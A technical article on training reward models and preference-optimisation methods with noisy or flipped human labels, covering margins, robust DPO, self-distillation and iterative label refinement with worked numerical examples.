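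In preference training, a margin therefore serves as a target for the gap rather than as a way of finding the correct label. With a target of m, the hinge loss is max(0, m − s), and the logistic version is

loss = −log σ(s − m)

Setting m = 0 gives the usual loss for reward models. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this general form to describe several existing methods. SimPO, for example, uses the same m for every pair and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant. Developers can also make m larger for pairs where annotators rate one answer "significantly better" than for pairs where they rate it "slightly better". Unlike a fixed margin, a margin based on these ratings adds information about each pair.

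With the logistic loss, the push towards the recorded answer is σ(m − s), where m is the margin and s is the gap. A margin of 1 raises the push from 0.50 to 0.73 at a gap of zero, and from 0.95 to 0.98 at a gap of −3, where the recorded answer is more likely to have been flipped.

### One hundred judgments of one pair

Suppose that 100 people judge the same pair and 70 of them prefer A. For gaps between −1 and 1, the hinge loss with a margin of 1 adds up to

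70(1 − s) + 30(1 + s) = 100 − 40s

The sum falls until s reaches 1. Above 1, the 70 marks for A add nothing and the 30 marks for B add more and more, so the best gap is 1. If the split is 95 to 5, the sum is 100 − 90s up to the same point, and the best gap is again 1.

Without a margin, the logistic loss is smallest when σ(s) equals A's share of the marks, so the best gap s is log(70/30) = 0.85 for the first split and log(95/5) = 2.94 for the second. A fixed margin of 1 raises the best gap for the first split to 1.43, where the gradients from the two groups cancel because 70 × σ(1 − s) = 30 × σ(1 + s).

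The last two columns show what happens if flips reverse a random 20 per cent of the marks.

| Loss | 70–30 | 95–5 | 70–30 with flips (62–38) | 95–5 with flips (77–23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, margin 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | 0.85 | 2.94 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| Logistic, margin 1 | 1.43 | 3.90 | 0.87 | 1.93 |

The hinge loss discards the strength of the preference. It is also unaffected by flipped marks, as long as most marks remain correct. This suits a task where only the order matters, but the size of the gap between scores determines how far a policy trained on them moves towards the better answer.

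The fixed margin preserves the order of the gaps but makes them too large. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1.43 means that 81 per cent of people prefer A, not 70. A margin of 1 nearly doubles small gaps and adds about 1 to large ones. Flips shrink gaps, so the two effects can partly cancel. With 20 per cent flips, the margin happens to return the 70–30 pair almost exactly to 0.85, but it leaves the 95–5 pair a third below 2.94.

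Restoring both gaps takes a loss designed for a known flip rate ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula of one such loss, robust DPO:

loss = [(1 − ε) × loss of the mark − ε × loss of the opposite mark] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2, the best gaps for the 62–38 and 77–23 splits are 0.85 and 2.94, the same as without flips. Label smoothing adds the second term instead of subtracting it, which shrinks the 62–38 gap further, from 0.49 to 0.29.

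### Why a few flips can mislead a convex loss

In the example above, the model could set the gap for one pair freely. In practice, all pairs share one model, so flips on some pairs can reverse the order of others. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved this for algorithms that combine simple classifiers by weighted vote. For any rate of random flips between zero and one half, they construct four examples that such an algorithm learns perfectly from clean labels but gets half wrong when the training labels include the flips.

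Their theorem covers smooth convex losses that fall towards zero as the lead grows, such as the logistic loss. Convex means that each further step in the wrong direction adds at least as much penalty as the one before. The theorem as stated does not cover the hinge loss, because it has a kink.

The construction applies directly to preferences. Suppose that a reward model scores answers by a weighted sum of accuracy and length, and that 10 per cent of the marks on each of four pairs are flipped. The table shows how much the better answer exceeds the other on each feature, and the gap between their scores at the minimum of the logistic loss.

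| Pair | Accuracy difference | Length difference | Best score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.45 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

The better answer is more accurate in every pair, so a model that used only accuracy would order all four pairs correctly. The best fit instead gives accuracy a weight of 2.45 and length a weight of 9.3, and it scores the worse answer higher in pairs 2 and 3 because that answer is longer.

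The cause is pair 1. With nine correct marks for every flipped one, the best-fitting gap is log 9, or 2.2. Reaching that gap on pairs 2 to 4 through accuracy alone would require an accuracy weight of 110. Pair 1 would then have a gap of 110, and each flipped mark on it would add 110 to the loss. Using length to fit pair 4 gives a much lower loss, even though it puts pairs 2 and 3 in the wrong order.

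A bounded loss limits the penalty for a flipped mark. With σ(−s), the term that ROPO adds to DPO's loss, that penalty is at most 1, however large the gap. In the four-pair example, σ(−s) keeps falling as the accuracy weight grows, and it approaches its lowest possible value only when all four pairs are in the right order.

Bounded losses discard the strength of the preference, as ROPO's term does. They also push the model only weakly where it strongly disagrees with the recorded label, even if that label is correct. The loss of Lyu and colleagues is a hinge capped at 1. On a preference pair, it would not push the model once the gap was below zero, so an early mistake could persist, as it does in the alternating algorithm.

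Another response is to remove the pairs where a flipped mark could do the most damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) scores each pair by the distance between the features of its two answers, multiplied by β. Reversing the mark does not change this score, so the method can compute it without knowing which marks are flipped. It then drops a chosen number of the highest-scoring pairs, or reduces their weight. In the four-pair example, dropping pair 1 solves the problem, because an accuracy weight of 110 and a length weight of zero then fit the other three pairs exactly. But this method also discards correctly marked pairs, often the most clear-cut ones.

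A more flexible model avoids the problem without a new loss. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the result to the use of linear models rather than convex losses. A model that could set each gap separately would give all four pairs a gap of 2.2 and order them correctly. The neural networks used in reward models are closer to this than to a linear model. But with only one mark per pair, a flexible network can also memorise each flipped mark.

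### Ten reward models as judges

The best-known study of margins on noisy human preferences, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), used Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on only about 63 per cent of comparisons, so the data is noisy.

To measure the strength of each preference, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders. They defined strength as the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, averaged over the ten models. It was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so the models on average scored the rejected answer higher in these pairs, even though they had been trained to do the opposite.

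They checked the measure against GPT-4's judgments of validation pairs, in groups of 500:

| Preference strength | Agreement between the human mark and GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Lowest group | 16.4% |
| Near zero | 54.4% |
| Highest group | 95.6% |

On most of the pairs with the lowest strength, the models and GPT-4 both favour the answer that the annotator rejected. The close calls are the pairs with strengths near zero.

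Wang and colleagues then trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data. The models trained on the lowest 20 per cent did worse than random guessing on the validation set, those trained on the next 20 per cent did about as well as guessing, and the rest learned useful preferences. Reversing the marks on the lowest 20 per cent clearly improved the models trained on those pairs, which fits the rule that reversal helps when more than half of the selected marks are flips.

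The ten models are not independent, however, because they all learned from the same annotators. If most annotators share a bias, it would look like a strong preference, and the method would reverse the minority's correct labels. GPT-4's agreement is reassuring only where GPT-4 does not have the same bias.

The strengths also served as margins, so pairs with a large average gap got a large target. The printed formula puts the margin outside the logistic function, where it would have no effect on training, but it must be inside to match the description. A pair with a strength of −5.9 then gets a target of −5.9. When the pair's gap is −5.9, the margin lowers the push towards the suspect mark from almost 1 to 0.5, but does not reverse it.

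When a pair has only one mark, the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap grows, with or without a margin. With label smoothing that treats the mark as 90 per cent certain, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, and training shrinks any larger gap. This may explain the results on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, where ordinary training quickly overfitted. Adding margins alone helped only slightly there, smoothing helped a lot, and the combination worked particularly well.

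On the full dataset, Wang and colleagues compared ordinary training with four alternatives: reversing suspect marks, adding margins, doing both, and combining margins with smoothing of the suspect marks. Ordinary training and margins alone scored highest on the original validation marks, which contain the same kind of noise as the training data. On marks from GPT-4, the accuracy of those two methods fluctuated, while the three methods that reversed or smoothed suspect marks were stable and did better overall. Adding margins alone therefore did not stop the reward model from overfitting to the noise.

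### Margins that change during training

Newer methods adjust the margin to the model's current scores. Sun and colleagues use a larger margin when the model scores the answer recorded as preferred well above the other, and a smaller one when the gap is narrow or reversed. They report an average gain of 4.4 per cent over other methods on benchmarks where a language model judges the answers. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.1 to 39.0 per cent, but the raw win rate only from 33.3 to 34.3 per cent.

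We can infer little from these gains about pairs that people label the wrong way round, because the training data had no human mistakes and relatively few close calls. A reward model scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the training pair.

The formula also suggests that the method would do little about flipped labels that the model already doubts. The method treats the margins as shares of a total, so they must be positive. At a gap of −3, reducing the margin from 1 to almost zero lowers the push only from 0.98 to 0.95. The adjustment matters more for pairs with a gap near zero and for pairs that the model orders as recorded. At a gap of 3, raising the margin from 1 to 2 more than doubles the push, from 0.12 to 0.27.

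Sun and colleagues describe their method as a form of label smoothing that adapts to each pair. Their derivation shows that the two losses have the same value, but not the same gradient. Smoothing reduces the gap between the two answers' scores once it exceeds the target, whereas a margin always widens the gap in favour of the recorded answer. Weighting the records by reliability can compensate for this, and RE-PO, which uses such weights, improved SimPO.

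*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) obtains margins from a different kind of judgment, namely which of two preferences is stronger. Its noise test makes mistakes in this judgment more likely when the two strengths are similar. For strengths of 3 and 1, the chance of a mistake is 12 per cent at the basic noise setting and 27 per cent at double that setting. The method held up well under this noise, which shows that the margins can tolerate errors in judgments of strength. The test doesn't show that they protect against labels that mark the wrong answer as better, because it adds no errors of that kind.

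## Training a model on its own predictions

Self-distillation replaces flipped labels, which a margin would leave in the data. Developers train one model, the teacher, on the noisy labels, then train a second model with the same architecture, the student, on the teacher's predictions. The student gets no new information, but it is often more accurate than the teacher when many labels are wrong. Self-distillation can also work with only two possible labels, but the version that borrows from partial-label learning erases the feedback in that case.

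### How neighbours outvote a wrong label

Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, calculated what the student learns in a simplified setting. (A later version, *Rethinking Self-Distillation*, appeared at ICLR in 2025.) A fixed network turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, and only a final layer learns from the labels. Training includes regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The analysis also assumes that

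- two inputs from the same class always have the same similarity, which is higher than that of two inputs from different classes;
- all classes are equally common, both in reality and in the noisy labels;
- scores are small enough for a straight line to approximate the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities.

The models form a chain in which each one trains on the predictions of the one before. For a training example, model number t (the teacher is number 1) then predicts

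pᵗ × recorded label + (qᵗ − pᵗ) × average recorded label in the example's true class + (1 − qᵗ) × equal probabilities

Here p and q are between 0 and 1, and q is larger than p. The model is not given the true class, which enters the formula only because examples of the same class have similar features. An example's own label loses influence fastest, so its neighbours' labels count for relatively more.

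Suppose that the data contains ten photographs of Anna, five labelled Anna, three labelled Boris and two labelled Chen. With p = 0.4, q = 0.8 and three possible names, the models predict the following for a photograph labelled Boris:

| Model | Anna | Boris | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 27% | 59% | 15% |
| First student | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Second student | 39% | 36% | 25% |
| Ninth student | 35% | 33% | 32% |

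The second student corrects the label. In later rounds, all three probabilities approach one third. Anna still has the highest probability in the formula, but real features vary, and that variation can easily erase a lead of two points. Jeong and Chung therefore expect a few rounds to help but many to do harm.

They also derive how far ahead the correct label must be. Its share of the labels in its class must exceed the share of every wrong label by more than

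1 / ((q/p)ᵗ − 1)

When q is twice p, this is 33 percentage points for the first student, 14 for the second and 7 for the third. Anna leads Boris by 20 points, so the correction takes two students.

Regularisation is essential because without it, p and q both equal 1, and every model in the chain returns the recorded label. In general, unless something prevents it, a student with the same architecture and inputs as its teacher can minimise its loss by copying the teacher exactly, including any wrong labels the teacher has memorised.

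### Training on the top two labels

Jeong and Chung link self-distillation to partial-label learning by turning the teacher's predictions into candidate sets. The student trains on the teacher's two most probable labels, each weighted one half.

In the example, the teacher's top two labels are Boris and Anna for a photograph labelled Boris, and Chen and Anna for one labelled Chen. For a photograph labelled Anna, the second label is Boris, the most common wrong label. All ten sets therefore contain Anna, eight contain Boris and two contain Chen. A single student trained on these sets classifies all ten photographs correctly, whereas ordinary distillation needed two rounds to do so.

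According to their theorem, the correct label only has to be the most common one in its class, by any margin. But their formula also requires the errors to be spread over several labels, a condition missing from the 2024 version of the theorem. If all five wrong labels were Boris, every set would be {Anna, Boris}, and the student would give the two names equal probability.

Jeong and Chung tested the method on images with randomly chosen wrong labels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

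| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10: teacher | Third student | Top-two student | CIFAR-100: teacher | Third student | Top-two student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68.1 | 70.7 | 69.6 | 51.2 | 52.7 | 52.0 |
| 75% | 60.8 | 63.9 | 65.3 | 47.7 | 50.3 | 50.4 |
| 80% | 49.7 | 52.6 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 45.3 | 47.5 |
| 85% | 30.7 | 32.3 | 38.0 | 35.3 | 38.4 | 42.2 |

The top-two student does slightly worse than a student trained on the teacher's exact probabilities when 70 per cent of labels are wrong, and clearly better at 80 per cent and above. At lower error rates, the exact probabilities are probably worth keeping.

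In a second test, one wrong label was twice as likely as each of the others, and the results depended on the number of classes. On CIFAR-100 with 85 per cent of labels wrong, the gains were about as large as with evenly spread errors. Three rounds of distillation raised accuracy from 34.9 to 38.4 per cent, and the top-two student reached 42.5 per cent. With 100 classes, the most common wrong label made up less than 2 per cent of a class, compared with 15 per cent for the correct label. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the same error rate made the most common wrong label more frequent than the correct one, at 17 per cent compared with 15. Three rounds of distillation then lowered accuracy from 24.4 to 21.9 per cent, and the top-two student reached 24.9 per cent. With 70 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, three rounds raised accuracy by about three points, while the top-two student was about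 two points less accurate than its teacher.

### What happens with two labels

A preference pair has only two labels, so the teacher's top two are always A and B. Each gets a weight of one half, regardless of what the annotator marked or the teacher predicted. Jeong and Chung's formula then gives a prediction of 50 per cent for every pair, and a reward model trained on these predictions would learn to score all answers to a prompt equally. This discards what the teacher learned, whereas PRODEN's update leaves the model's predictions on such a pair unchanged.

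Choosing the best of five answers would let the top two exclude three, but it does not solve the problem. Averaging the labels across prompts is meaningless because "answer B" to one prompt has nothing to do with "answer B" to another, unlike the names Anna and Boris, which refer to the same people in every photograph. Safety categories keep their meaning across items, so the top-two method could work there if reviewers confuse each category with several others.

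DIRK, one of the stronger algorithms in the PLENCH comparison, also uses self-distillation, but it corrects the teacher's predictions so that labels in the candidate set rank above those outside it. This is useful when the set is certain to contain the correct label. On a preference pair, it would always rank the marked answer first, even when the label has been flipped.

Ordinary self-distillation still works with two labels. If a share ρ of the marks are flipped, the correct label's share exceeds the wrong label's by 1 − 2ρ. When q is twice p, the first student can correct flips at rates of up to 33 per cent, the second up to 43 per cent and the third up to 47 per cent.

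Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, study this two-class case. They also use a straight-line approximation, but they bound the error it introduces. They assume that inputs from the same class are equally similar and that inputs from different classes have nothing in common. At low flip rates, the teacher corrects every flipped label. At very high rates, neither model corrects any. In between, the student corrects them all and the teacher corrects none. For one strength of regularisation, they prove that this middle range includes flip rates from 37.5 to 46.1 per cent. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, the teacher would be right on 60 per cent of examples and the student on all of them.

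These theorems describe the training examples. A new example has no recorded label that could be wrong, and in this idealised setting the teacher would already classify it correctly. Self-distillation can improve accuracy on new data only because real features don't fully match the idealised assumptions.

The correction also costs confidence. Suppose that 30 per cent of marks are flips, with p = 0.4 and q = 0.8 as before:

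| Prediction for the better answer | Correctly marked pairs | Flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 78% | 38% |
| First student | 68% | 52% |

The student orders all the pairs correctly, but the Bradley-Terry score gap on the correctly marked ones shrinks from 1.27 to 0.74. A reward model would therefore understate how much better the preferred answers are.

### Going against the recorded labels

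Das and Sanghavi tested self-distillation on image collections with about 100 to 260 classes. Students trained only on the teacher's predictions gained more accuracy as the noise increased. On Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects, accuracy fell by 0.04 points with clean labels but rose by 2.5 points with 10 per cent random label errors, 6.1 with 30 per cent and 8.5 with 50 per cent. On pictures of food, the gain with 50 per cent random errors was only 1.1 points.

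Many versions of distillation train the student on a mixture of predictions and recorded labels:

target = ξ × teacher's prediction + (1 − ξ) × recorded label

The weight ξ is normally between 0 and 1. Das and Sanghavi analyzed linear regression and found that the best value grows with the noise and can exceed 1, which gives the recorded label a negative weight. Values above 1 also helped in classification. On Caltech-256 with half the labels wrong, raising ξ from 1 to 1.5 increased the gain from 8.5 to 10.0 points. With a different image network, the gain rose from 2.0 points at ξ = 1 to 5.9 at ξ = 3.5.

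On a preference pair, a weight ξ above 1 can reverse a mark. RE-PO's update does not do this as long as the annotator's estimated reliability is better than chance. If the teacher gives the marked answer a probability of 62 per cent and ξ is 1.5, the target is 1.5 × 0.62 − 0.5 = 0.43, so the student learns to prefer the other answer. This weight reverses every mark to which the teacher gives less than 67 per cent. Many correct marks on close pairs fall below that threshold, so a setting that helps when half of 256-class labels are wrong could do serious harm when training on preference data.

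### Hard labels and repeated rounds

The theories so far assume that a good enough classifier could separate the classes perfectly. Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, drop this assumption. Their data forms two overlapping clouds of points, centred at v and −v. They flip some of the labels and calculate the error of a linear classifier after each round, using the best settings at every step. The calculation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, but its results matched computer simulations.

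In the setting that Takanami and colleagues studied, self-distillation helps mostly by correcting labels. Without flipped labels, one round of distillation lowered the error by less than 0.4 points. With flipped labels, a student trained only on the teacher's choice of label improved nearly as much in most conditions as one trained on the teacher's exact probabilities. They found that the extra information in those probabilities, which researchers often credit for the benefit of self-distillation, matters little. On preference data, however, training on bare labels would discard the strength of each preference, as the hinge loss does.

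The gain from retraining also depends on the amount of data. With 40 per cent of labels flipped and more than about ten examples per feature, three rounds brought the error close to that of training on clean labels. The starting error was already fairly low with that much data, so the largest gains came with moderate amounts. With fewer than about 0.2 examples per feature, even ten rounds changed little, because the teacher was too weak to correct the labels.

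Retraining a model on its own predictions too many times can destroy what it has learned. In a limiting case with equally common classes and very strong regularisation, a model retrained endlessly ends up guessing at random if there are fewer than Δ² examples per feature, where Δ is the variance within each cloud of examples. Takanami and colleagues recommend stopping after a few rounds.

They tested the predictions by training a classifier to tell cats from dogs with 40 per cent of the labels flipped. One round of training the classifier on its own predictions lowered the error by about five points with a moderate amount of data and by almost nothing with a large amount. A better image network left less room for improvement.

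When the classes were unequal in size, the classifier's constant term also drifted, and the classifier assigned too many examples to one class. Preference data can avoid this problem because randomly swapping the answers makes the two classes equally common, and a difference between two scores has no constant term.

### When similar examples have opposite labels

Averaging removes errors only if similar examples share a label. Jeong and Chung checked this on CIFAR-100 with a pretrained network. The average similarity was 0.54 between images of the same class and 0.45 between images of different classes, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.11. Many images are therefore more similar to some images of other classes than to some of their own class, and the difference shows up reliably only in averages over many images.

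In preference data, two nearly identical examples can have opposite labels, because swapping the two answers also swaps the label. The pairs (A, B) and (B, A) contain the same words, so a method that ignored order when measuring similarity would average their labels and get 50 per cent.

A reward model avoids this by scoring each answer separately. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the gap between two scores depends on the features of the first answer minus those of the second. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of this difference too, so a mark for the more accurate answer in one pair counts as evidence for the more accurate answer in other pairs, whichever position it is in. The two clouds of Takanami and colleagues have the same symmetry, which makes their model the closest of the three to preference data.

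But pairs marked "first answer better" don't form a cluster the way photographs of Anna do, because answers win for different reasons, such as accuracy or politeness. Their common feature is that the first answer scores higher, so a method has to use the scores to correct errors.

Suppose the correct order of four answers is A, B, C, D, and different annotators compare all six pairs. Five marks are correct, and one is a flip that puts D above A. A and B then have two wins each, and C and D have one each. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 1.1 for A and B and 0 for C and D. The model gives A a 75 per cent chance of being better than D, although the only annotator who compared them marked D as better. But because of the flip, the model rates A and B as equal.

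In this example, the shared scores correct the flip before any distillation. A student trained on the model's probabilities without regularisation would learn the same scores. Distillation would make a difference only if it changed the predictions, for example by raising A's predicted chance of winning from 75 to 100 per cent.

When each prompt has only one pair, evidence about which response is better has to come from other prompts, through the features. Two solutions to a maths problem may differ in one digit and have almost the same features. Marks on other pairs help only if the features encode whether that digit is right. If the features mainly encode length and style, a model trained on those marks will favour the longer or more polished solution. The experiments of Jeong and Chung, Das and Sanghavi, and Takanami and colleagues all used images or artificial data, so they do not show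 how often text features capture the difference that matters.

### Iterative Label Refinement

This kind of correction is better suited to demonstrations than to preference marks. A prompt has countless possible answers, so narrowing them down to two, the demonstration and the model's own answer, rules out almost all of them. A comparison can then choose between the two. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) built a method called ILR on this idea in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*.

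Measuring success required tasks with known answers and a supervisor that makes mistakes. The experiments therefore used school maths problems, database queries, and instructions that include unsafe requests, with a small language model supervising a larger one. Gemma 2B supervised Mistral 7B on maths and instructions, and it supervised Llama 3 70B on database queries. Mistral 7B supervised Llama 3 70B on maths.

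The small model first learned from correct demonstrations and then wrote flawed ones for new prompts. For the comparisons, Ye and colleagues trained another copy of the small model to tell correct demonstrations from weaker answers written by partly trained versions of it. The errors were therefore a weak model's systematic mistakes, which are harder to remove than randomly flipped labels.

Large models trained on the flawed demonstrations did better than their supervisors in all four settings, but much worse than the same models trained on correct demonstrations. ILR tries to close this gap by improving the data:

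1. It splits the demonstrations into two halves.
2. It trains one copy of the large model on each half.
3. Each copy answers the prompts from the half it has not seen.
4. The supervisor compares each new answer with the existing demonstration.
5. New answers that the supervisor prefers replace the old ones, up to 15 per cent of the dataset per round, starting with its most confident choices.

A fresh copy of the large model then trains on the whole updated dataset, and the cycle repeats. The split reduces copying, because a model given a prompt it had trained on would tend to repeat the flawed demonstration. In the tests with simulated supervisors, the fourth step also skipped new answers that were too similar to the old ones, such as maths solutions with the same final answer.

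ILR improved the large model more than DPO did in all four settings. DPO improved the model trained on demonstrations little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. DPO did help on the maths task when Ye and colleagues replaced the supervisor's comparisons with perfect ones.

They trace DPO's failure to β, the setting that keeps a model close to its starting point. A small β worked best with perfect comparisons, but with unreliable ones it let the model learn the supervisor's mistakes and lose accuracy. Only a large β gave any improvement in that case, but it also kept the model close to a starting point full of errors from the demonstrations. ILR starts again from the base model in every round, so the new model can differ greatly from the previous one. A wrong comparison still does harm in ILR, but it does so by adding one bad demonstration to the data, rather than by pushing the model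 away from a good answer as in DPO.

The supervisor's comparisons were necessary. When Ye and colleagues replaced the same share of demonstrations with the model's own answers without these comparisons, accuracy fell, even though the model was better than its supervisor.

Ye and colleagues argue that the data improves as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time, but this holds only if the new answers are better at least as often as the old ones. Suppose the old answer is better for 300 prompts and the new one for 200, and the supervisor is right 55 per cent of the time. It would make 110 good replacements and 135 bad ones. To break even, it would have to be right 60 per cent of the time. The supervisor has to become more accurate as the demonstrations improve, although the limit on replacements helps by keeping only the most confident choices.

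A study with people gave similar results. Online workers wrote demonstrations for 1,000 instructions, with one to two minutes for each, and later compared answers in 30 to 60 seconds. One worker had described a "random forest" as a kind of woodland, and another replaced this with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method. In both rounds, workers chose the model's answer with at least moderate confidence for more than 20 per cent of the questions, though less often in the second. GPT-4o judged the resulting models. ILR kept improving over the two rounds, while DPO with a small β improved quickly and then levelled off.

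The human results most resembled the simulations with flawed demonstrations and reliable comparisons, so the workers' comparisons were probably fairly accurate even under time pressure. The study is therefore weaker evidence about people who cannot judge the answers at all. Ye and colleagues also tested only DPO, not training with a separate reward model.

### Distilled reward models and preference labels

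Newer methods also add information to the model's own predictions. In *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher and student are the same language model, but the teacher has extra information in its prompt. The method treats the teacher's answer as preferred to the student's and trains the student on that pair using a method related to DPO. No annotator labels the pair, so human error can't flip the label, but the label is wrong whenever the extra information fails to produce a better answer.

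Other work uses separate teachers. *RM-OPD* (2026) trains three specialist reward models on about 74,000 preference pairs in mathematics, code and safety. A general reward model then writes its own judgments of the answers and learns from the probabilities that the specialists give to each word or word fragment. The general model never trains on the preference labels, so a flipped label can affect it only if a specialist has learned that label. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) treats a teacher's scores as uncertain and gives every possible ranking of the answers a probability. The student learns to match these probabilities, which preserves the strength of each preference.

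*RM-Distiller* (2026) uses a language model as the teacher and, where the data already has preference labels, keeps only the pairs where the teacher's choice matches the label. If 20 per cent of labels are flipped and the teacher independently gets 20 per cent of pairs wrong, this keeps 68 per cent of pairs, and only 6 per cent of those have flipped labels, but half of the discarded labels are correct. With self-distillation, the errors would not be independent, because the teacher would have learned from the same labels. Its choices would match many of the flipped labels, so more of them would stay in the data.

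## Errors that depend on the example or are shared by annotators

Most of the experiments so far flipped labels at random, with the same probability for every pair. Human mistakes are more common on close or difficult comparisons, and several annotators can make the same one. A method that looks for labels that disagree with the rest may then remove correct labels and keep wrong ones.

### What a high loss can mean

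*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an appointment moved to 10 AM. One answer gives that time and the other gives 2 PM, so nearly every annotator will choose the first. In the paper's second example, one answer offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and annotators are likely to disagree.

The same annotator can also be reliable on one comparison and unreliable on the next. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. In another dataset, PluriHarms, the typical annotator did so on about a third. RE-PO gives each annotator a single reliability, which averages over this variation.

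Many methods look for errors among the records with a high loss, where the model gives the recorded label a low probability, but a high loss can also mean that the model is wrong. Suppose a reward model is trained on 1,000 marks. On 800 easy pairs, annotators flip 5 per cent of the marks and the model orders every pair correctly. On 200 hard pairs, they flip 30 per cent, and the model orders half of the pairs wrongly, regardless of which marks are flips. The table counts the marks that agree and disagree with the model.

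| | Flips | Correct marks |
|---|---|---|
| Mark disagrees with the model (high loss) | 70 | 70 |
| Mark agrees with the model (low loss) | 30 | 830 |

Removing the high-loss records would remove 70 of the 100 flips, but also half of the 140 correct marks on hard pairs. The damage is greatest on the 100 hard pairs that the model orders wrongly, which would lose all 70 of the correct marks that could have taught the model the right order. Only the 30 flips would remain on those pairs, and they all agree with the model's wrong order.

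Co-teaching (2018) trains two networks, each on the examples that have low loss under the other. This helps when the networks make different mistakes, but the same examples are likely to be hard for both.

The same ambiguity affects estimates of how noisy a dataset is. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from largely the same group, used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained model assigns low probability. Cleanlab flagged 4 per cent of the labels in HelpSteer, a set of human ratings, 39 per cent in Anthropic's comparisons and 48 per cent in SHP, another set of human preferences. When there are two possible labels, a model that had learned nothing would disagree with about half the labels in a dataset, so the 48 per cent for SHP may reflect a poor model as much as poor labels.

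### Correcting for one known flip rate

If every mark has the same known probability ε of being a flip, a method can cancel the effect of the flips without finding any of them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, look for a new loss whose average over possible flips equals the ordinary loss of the correct mark:

(1 − ε) × new loss of the correct mark + ε × new loss of the flip = ordinary loss of the correct mark

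A second equation has the two marks swapped. Solving both gives the robust DPO loss, which restored the 70–30 and 95–5 preferences in the discussion of margins:

new loss = [(1 − ε) × loss of the mark − ε × loss of the opposite mark] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the model gives the better answer in a pair a lead of 1, and ε is 0.2. The ordinary loss is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a flipped one. The new losses are −0.02 and 1.65, and their average, weighted 80 to 20, is 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss for a correct label.

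The new loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the push of every record, which is 0.33 in this case. Flips therefore push harder in the wrong direction than they do under DPO, whereas RE-PO weakens the push of suspicious records. The correction works because correct marks outnumber flips. With eight correct marks and two flips, the net push towards the better answer is

8 × 0.60 − 2 × 1.06 = 2.7

which is exactly what ten correct marks would give under DPO. Without the correction, the net push would be only 0.7.

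This cancellation needs many marks on similar pairs. If a pair has only one mark, the push never falls below 0.33, however far apart the scores already are, so a flexible network could keep widening the gap on a flipped pair until training ended.

The correction also makes the training data less informative. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. This factor is about 2.8 at a flip rate of 20 per cent and 25 at 40 per cent. Their guarantee assumes a known flip rate, a simplified policy that is linear in its features, and training answers that cover all those features. In practice, they choose the flip rate by cross-validation.

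Their main experiment used GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true scores, and they flipped 40 per cent of the resulting preferences at random. After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO reached an average score of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data. Ordinary DPO reached 0.88, and DPO with label smoothing reached 0.83. With a separate reward model, the corrected loss gave 0.94, compared with 0.78 for the ordinary loss.

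These are good results, but the experiment left out pairs with similar scores, where people make most of their mistakes. To get clean data, Chowdhury and colleagues kept only pairs whose true scores differed by more than 0.1, then flipped their labels at a constant rate.

On a dialogue task, with an assumed flip rate of 10 per cent, robust DPO raised Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51 per cent over the model before preference training, compared with 46 per cent for DPO and 39 per cent for label smoothing. Robust DPO's advantage over DPO is much smaller here than in the experiment with random flips.

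A single rate can distort the scores when the real rates differ. Suppose that annotators flip 5 per cent of marks on easy pairs and 35 per cent on hard ones, and a developer corrects for the average, 20 per cent. Say that 90 per cent of people prefer the better answer in an easy pair and 60 per cent in a hard one. The recorded shares are then 86 and 53 per cent. The correction turns a recorded share q into

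(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

which gives 110 per cent for the easy pair and 55 per cent for the hard one. A share above 100 per cent is impossible, so the loss has no minimum and training widens the gap on the easy pair without limit. On the hard pair, the score gap is 0.20 when it should be 0.41.

### Why the marks do not reveal each example's error rate

The obvious remedy is to give each example its own rate. For ratings of single answers, let μ be the probability that a good answer gets the label "bad" and ν the probability that a bad answer gets the label "good". The corrected loss for an answer labelled "good" is then

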